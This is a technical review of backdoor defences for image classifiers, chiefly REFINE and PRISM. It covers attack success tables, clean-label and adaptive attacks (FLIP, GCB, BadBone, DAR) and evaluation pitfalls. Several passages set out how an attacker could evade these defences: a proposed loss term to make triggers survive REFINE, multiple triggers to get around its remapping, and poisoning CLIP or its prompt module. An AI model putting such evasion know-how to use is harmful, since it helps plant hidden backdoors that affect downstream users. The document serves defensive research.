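| IAD | 91.5 / 95.0 | 91.1 / 6.0 | 98.3 / 67.3 | 98.4 / 0.0 |
| SSBA | 93.0 / 97.3 | 60.9 / 5.9 | 98.3 / 95.8 | 98.3 / 0.8 |
| CTRL | 93.6 / 95.9 | 91.1 / 4.8 | 98.4 / 79.5 | 98.3 / 0.2 |
| SIG | 93.6 / 93.9 | 90.5 / 0.3 | 98.4 / 78.2 | 98.1 / 0.5 |
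| Label-Consistent | 93.4 / 98.4 | 91.5 / 2.0 | 98.4 / 80.5 | 98.3 / 0.0 |
| FLIP | 89.9 / 99.2 | 88.8 / 30.3 | 95.6 / 38.8 | 94.6 / 25.1 |
| GCB | 88.6 / 100 | 86.4 / 100 | 97.3 / 98.6 | 96.9 / 93.0 |
| Average | 92.0 / 96.4 | 86.9 / 14.3 | 98.0 / 79.0 | 97.7 / 11.0 |

REFINE kept ASR at 6% or less against the first nine attacks. Five of those nine were not among the seven attacks in REFINE's main experiments, so these results support it much more broadly than the earlier rerun with BadNets. REFINE also had the lowest average ASR of the eight existing defences on both datasets. The next best, a pruning method called LPP, averaged 28.8% on CIFAR-10 and 20.4% on GTSRB. As in the REFINE paper, ASR doesn't measure how many triggered images received their true labels.

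Clean accuracy was less reliable. REFINE lowered BA by about three points or less for nine of the CIFAR-10 models, but by 8 points for WaNet and 32 for SSBA, an attack that gives each image its own faint trigger. The most likely explanation for the 32-point drop is that the U-Net's training went wrong on that model, since REFINE did not lower BA for SSBA on GTSRB, and BA with REFINE hardly varied between attacks in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. A defender could notice this without labels by checking how often the defended model agrees with the original on clean images.

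The paper calls the comparison "data-free", although REFINE needs training images. Xu, Yang and colleagues probably trained REFINE on the full CIFAR-10 training set. They took each existing defence's settings from BackdoorBench or its official code, REFINE's code trains the U-Net on that set, and they give no separate data budget for REFINE. The BA of about 91% also suggests the full set, since REFINE lost 8 points with 10,000 images in its designers' tests. The paper's threat model rules out only labelled reference data, so it technically allows unlabelled training images. PRISM itself used no images in advance.

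### Why two attacks got through

FLIP and GCB are clean-image attacks, in which the attacker changes some training labels but no pixels. In many such attacks, the trigger is a visual feature that some ordinary images already have. Xu, Yang and colleagues argue that defences based on altering the input fail here because the trigger is as robust as any other feature of the image.

This can't fully explain REFINE's failure. If the trigger had simply survived the U-Net, the remapping would have kept ASR low. An ASR of 100% means the U-Net turned the triggered images into pictures of whichever class the remapping sends to the target. It must have learned this, and the pseudo-labels are the only plausible source.

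If the U-Net did train on the CIFAR-10 training set, the suspect model could have passed on the backdoor through its labels for those images. After a BadNets attack, the defender's clean copy of a poisoned image has no patch, so the suspect model usually labels it correctly. After a clean-image attack, the clean copy is identical to the poisoned image, and the model may have memorised the attacker's label for it. Up to 2,500 of the 50,000 pseudo-labels could be wrong in this way. REFINE's assumption that the defender has clean images is therefore not enough to prevent this.

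Other defences also struggled with GCB. On CIFAR-10, LPP left its ASR at 69.4%, and the remaining six left it at 100%.

### Using an outside model as a check

PRISM avoids this problem by getting a second opinion from a model that the attacker did not train. The main version uses CLIP. For each image, CLIP gives every class a score based on how well the image matches the class name and how closely it resembles earlier images that PRISM accepted for that class. PRISM then calculates a margin for the suspect model's answer ŷ:

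Δ = exp( S_ŷ − max over i ≠ ŷ of S_i ),

where S_i is CLIP's score for class *i*. If the suspect model calls a cat an automobile, and CLIP gives "automobile" 0.20 and "cat" 0.29, then Δ is e^−0.09, or about 0.91. If the suspect model had answered "cat", Δ would be at least 1.

PRISM accepts the suspect model's answer if Δ is above a threshold and otherwise uses CLIP's answer. Each class's threshold is normally two standard deviations below its average margin, with a correction for skewed distributions. PRISM updates these statistics as images arrive.

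PRISM reduced ASR to 1.1% for FLIP and 4.4% for GCB on CIFAR-10, where its average BA was 93.2%. On GTSRB, CLIP alone recognised only 25.1% of the signs, and PRISM's average BA was 93.4%, more than four points below REFINE's. With FLIP and GCB excluded, REFINE also had the lower average ASR on GTSRB, at 0.3% compared with PRISM's 3.1%. Checking against an outside model is therefore most useful when that model can recognise the images, or when the attacker may have used a clean-image attack.

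The approach also assumes that the outside model can be trusted. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors in CLIP. A backdoor with a different trigger or a different target did little harm, but one with the same trigger and target as the classifier's backdoor raised PRISM's ASR to 100%. They consider this unlikely because the attacker would have to compromise two separately distributed models. A simpler attack is to write the target class's name on the image. Adding the word "Plane" made CLIP alone misclassify 60.1% of images as airplanes and raised PRISM's ASR to 15.6%.

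Choosing an outside model is harder for specialist subjects, because a specialist model may come from an untrusted source. On microscope images of tissue, checking a backdoored classifier with CLIP lowered BA from 98.7% to 87.9%. Xu, Yang and colleagues then used CLIP to check a specialist model that contained the same backdoor, and used the specialist model to check the classifier. This gave a BA of 95.8% and an ASR of 4.5%.

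### An attacker who prepares for REFINE

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how REFINE works. The attacker simulates the defence with their own U-Net and random remapping, and then fine-tunes the backdoored model to minimise

L_adap = L_b + γ·L_refine.

Chen and colleagues define L_b as the loss from the original backdoor training and L_refine as REFINE's own loss, with the weight γ balancing the two. They reason that REFINE may have little effect on a model if L_refine is already low. The table gives BA and ASR in per cent.

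| Dataset | Ordinary attack, no defence | Ordinary attack, REFINE | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.74 / 100 | 90.71 / 1.07 | 84.53 / 100 | 83.05 / 0.98 |
| ImageNet subset | 66.94 / 99.59 | 69.00 / 0.70 | 58.39 / 100 | 60.53 / 1.09 |

The adaptive attack did not noticeably raise ASR, and it lowered BA by 7 to 9 points before any defence was applied, which might lead a buyer to reject the model. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of optimising several losses at once. They think the attack fails mainly because the defender chooses a new remapping and trains a new U-Net, both of which may differ entirely from the attacker's.

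With ten classes, there are more than 1.3 million possible remapping rules, but they give limited protection because the attacker doesn't need to guess the whole rule. To produce the label "automobile", they only need to know which of the other nine classes the remapping turns into "automobile". An attacker could plant nine triggers, one for each of those classes. If the triggers survived the U-Net, one of them would produce the intended label. An attacker who wants any wrong answer doesn't need to know the remapping at all.

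Most of the protection must therefore come from the U-Net, and this attack hardly tests it. L_refine rewards a model for classifying clean images correctly after reprogramming, which is also what the defender wants. Nothing in the objective rewards a trigger for surviving the U-Net. A more direct attack would add a term such as

CE( M′(F(T′(G(x)))), y_t ),

where G adds the trigger, T′ and M′ are the simulated U-Net and remapping, and y_t is the target label. The attacker would average this over many simulated defences, so that the backdoor did not depend on one of them. Such an attack might still fail, or might cost too much clean accuracy, but the published result doesn't rule it out.

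### BadBone: a backdoor that reprogramming activates

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that someone else later reprograms. The paper considers a victim who downloads an ImageNet model and learns a border that makes it do a new task. The backdoor is inactive in the downloaded model and activates only when an input has both the victim's border and the attacker's trigger.

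The attack rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker supplies the model and can change its weights.
- The attacker knows the victim's task and has images similar to the victim's.
- The victim learns the border without interference, but pairs old classes with new ones as the supplier recommends.

After the victim reprogrammed a backdoored ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, adding a white square to the corner of the images produced the target label for 98.66% of them, compared with 12.44% for a clean model reprogrammed in the same way. The backdoored model was also more accurate on the new task (91.04% compared with 51.58%) because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A victim comparing the two would probably choose the backdoored one. The main warning sign would be its lower accuracy on ImageNet, which was 72.03% compared with 76.15% for the clean model.

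Testing the downloaded model with the trigger alone would not reveal the backdoor, because on ImageNet images with the white square, the backdoored models predicted the target class 0.10% of the time, the same as clean models. The attack also worked when the victim learned a prompt in the form of a fixed-position patch instead of a border, with an ASR of 97.28% on a ResNet-18.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all six backdoored CIFAR-10 models. CLP, which prunes suspicious neurons, stopped the attack on a ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy on the new task from 77.52% to 52.10%, and they count this as a failure. But a clean ResNet-18 with a learned border reached only about 54%, so CLP mostly removed the extra accuracy that the attacker had added.

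REFINE was not one of the six, and no other published work appears to have tested it against BadBone. Two differences could protect it. REFINE's U-Net redraws the whole image, including the trigger's pixels, which a learned border leaves intact. REFINE also assigns the labels at random, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may work less well if the victim ignores the recommended assignment.

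Neither difference guarantees safety. The attack also worked with another kind of prompt, so the attacker needn't predict exactly how the victim will change the input, although a patch resembles a border much more than a U-Net does. The random assignment mainly prevents the attacker from choosing which wrong label appears. If someone did adapt BadBone to REFINE, a user who applied REFINE to an apparently clean model as a precaution would activate the backdoor.

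### Backdoors that clean images pass on

Copying the suspect model removed most backdoors in REFINE's black-box experiment because the copy learned only from clean images. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DAR, an attack designed to survive such copying. DAR searches the training set for a pattern that many images already share, such as a similar 4×4 patch of pixels in the bottom right corner. The attacker gives these images the target label without altering their pixels, and later activates the backdoor by pasting the pattern into other images.

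In formal terms, φ(x) extracts the corner of image *x*, p* is the chosen pattern, and the attacker relabels every image for which

d(φ(x), p*) < t,

where *d* measures distance and the cut-off *t* controls how many images qualify. Another version uses the coarse, low-frequency content of the image instead of a corner. In the main experiments, 5% of the images qualified for the corner version and 3% for the low-frequency one.

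Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet and distilled them into ResNet-18 copies using only clean images. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Attack | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11 | 0.11 |
| Blended | 99.89 | 0.10 |
| WaNet | 99.98 | 0.09 |
| DAR, corner patch | 99.95 | 96.23 |
| DAR, low frequencies | 100 | 96.65 |

As with the natural triggers in *INK*, the copy learns the backdoor from the original model's labels for clean images. Using photographs from another source, COCO, didn't help, as the ASR of both versions was 100% in the copy. Blurring triggered images or compressing them heavily didn't help either, and left ASR above 99% in the original model.

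Lee and colleagues did not test REFINE, but their results are relevant to both versions of it. In the black-box version, the surrogate would learn the backdoor as their copies did. In the main version, every image with the pattern would have the target label as its pseudo-label, so the U-Net would probably learn the same rule, which is the explanation suggested above for GCB. The remapping would not help in either version.

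They also tested DAR on a frozen CLIP model. Unlike in REFINE, where the frozen model is the suspect one, this model was clean and the attacker poisoned a small prompt module trained on top of it. The low-frequency version still reached an ASR of 99.80%. Freezing a model therefore doesn't prevent a backdoor from entering through the trained part, which in REFINE learns from the suspect model's labels.

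A defender might catch DAR by counting the pseudo-labels in each class. Each class makes up 0.1% of a balanced ImageNet set, but after this attack the target class should make up 3% to 5%. The check would be weaker on CIFAR-10, where relabelling 5% of the images would raise the target class's share from 10% to about 15%. Lee and colleagues do not report trying this check.

### Small datasets and hidden losses

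Most evidence about backdoor defences comes from small datasets. Of the 183 papers Abad and colleagues reviewed, over 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet set with 1,000 classes. About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence. REFINE also considered such an attacker and tested more attacks than most, but its largest dataset had 50 classes.

The number of classes affects how well a defence works. Abad and colleagues ran nearly 2,800 experiments with other defences, and many that worked on small datasets failed on the full ImageNet set, either leaving the backdoor active or ruining clean accuracy. Metasift was the one clear success, but it runs before training, so it can't help someone who buys a finished model.

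REFINE's contrastive loss would also be a problem at that scale, because in a batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 94% of the images would have no other image from their class to match. Larger batches would reduce the problem but need more memory.

Abad and colleagues also recommend testing defences on models without a backdoor. All the published REFINE results described here come from backdoored models. A buyer who applies REFINE as a precaution will often have a clean model, in which case any loss of accuracy brings no benefit.

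The average accuracy can also hide where a loss falls. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured it separately for each class *c* as

D_c = max( 0, accuracy before − accuracy after ).

In one CIFAR-100 test, a repair method lowered the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on one class fell by about 25 points. Another method lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 52 points. The worst-affected class was often not the attacker's target, and different repair methods tended to harm different classes.

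Song and colleagues studied methods that change a model's weights, so their findings apply to REFINE only by analogy. But REFINE may also affect classes unequally, because the remapping gives each one a different task. Turning cats into "airplanes" may be harder than turning frogs into "deer". REFINE's accuracy loss of 0.81 points against BadNets on CIFAR-10 amounts to 81 extra errors in 10,000 images. If they all fell in one class, that class would lose 8 points, or more if other classes improved. The 32-point drop for SSBA in the PRISM experiments could likewise reflect a moderate loss in every class or a near-total loss of accuracy in three.
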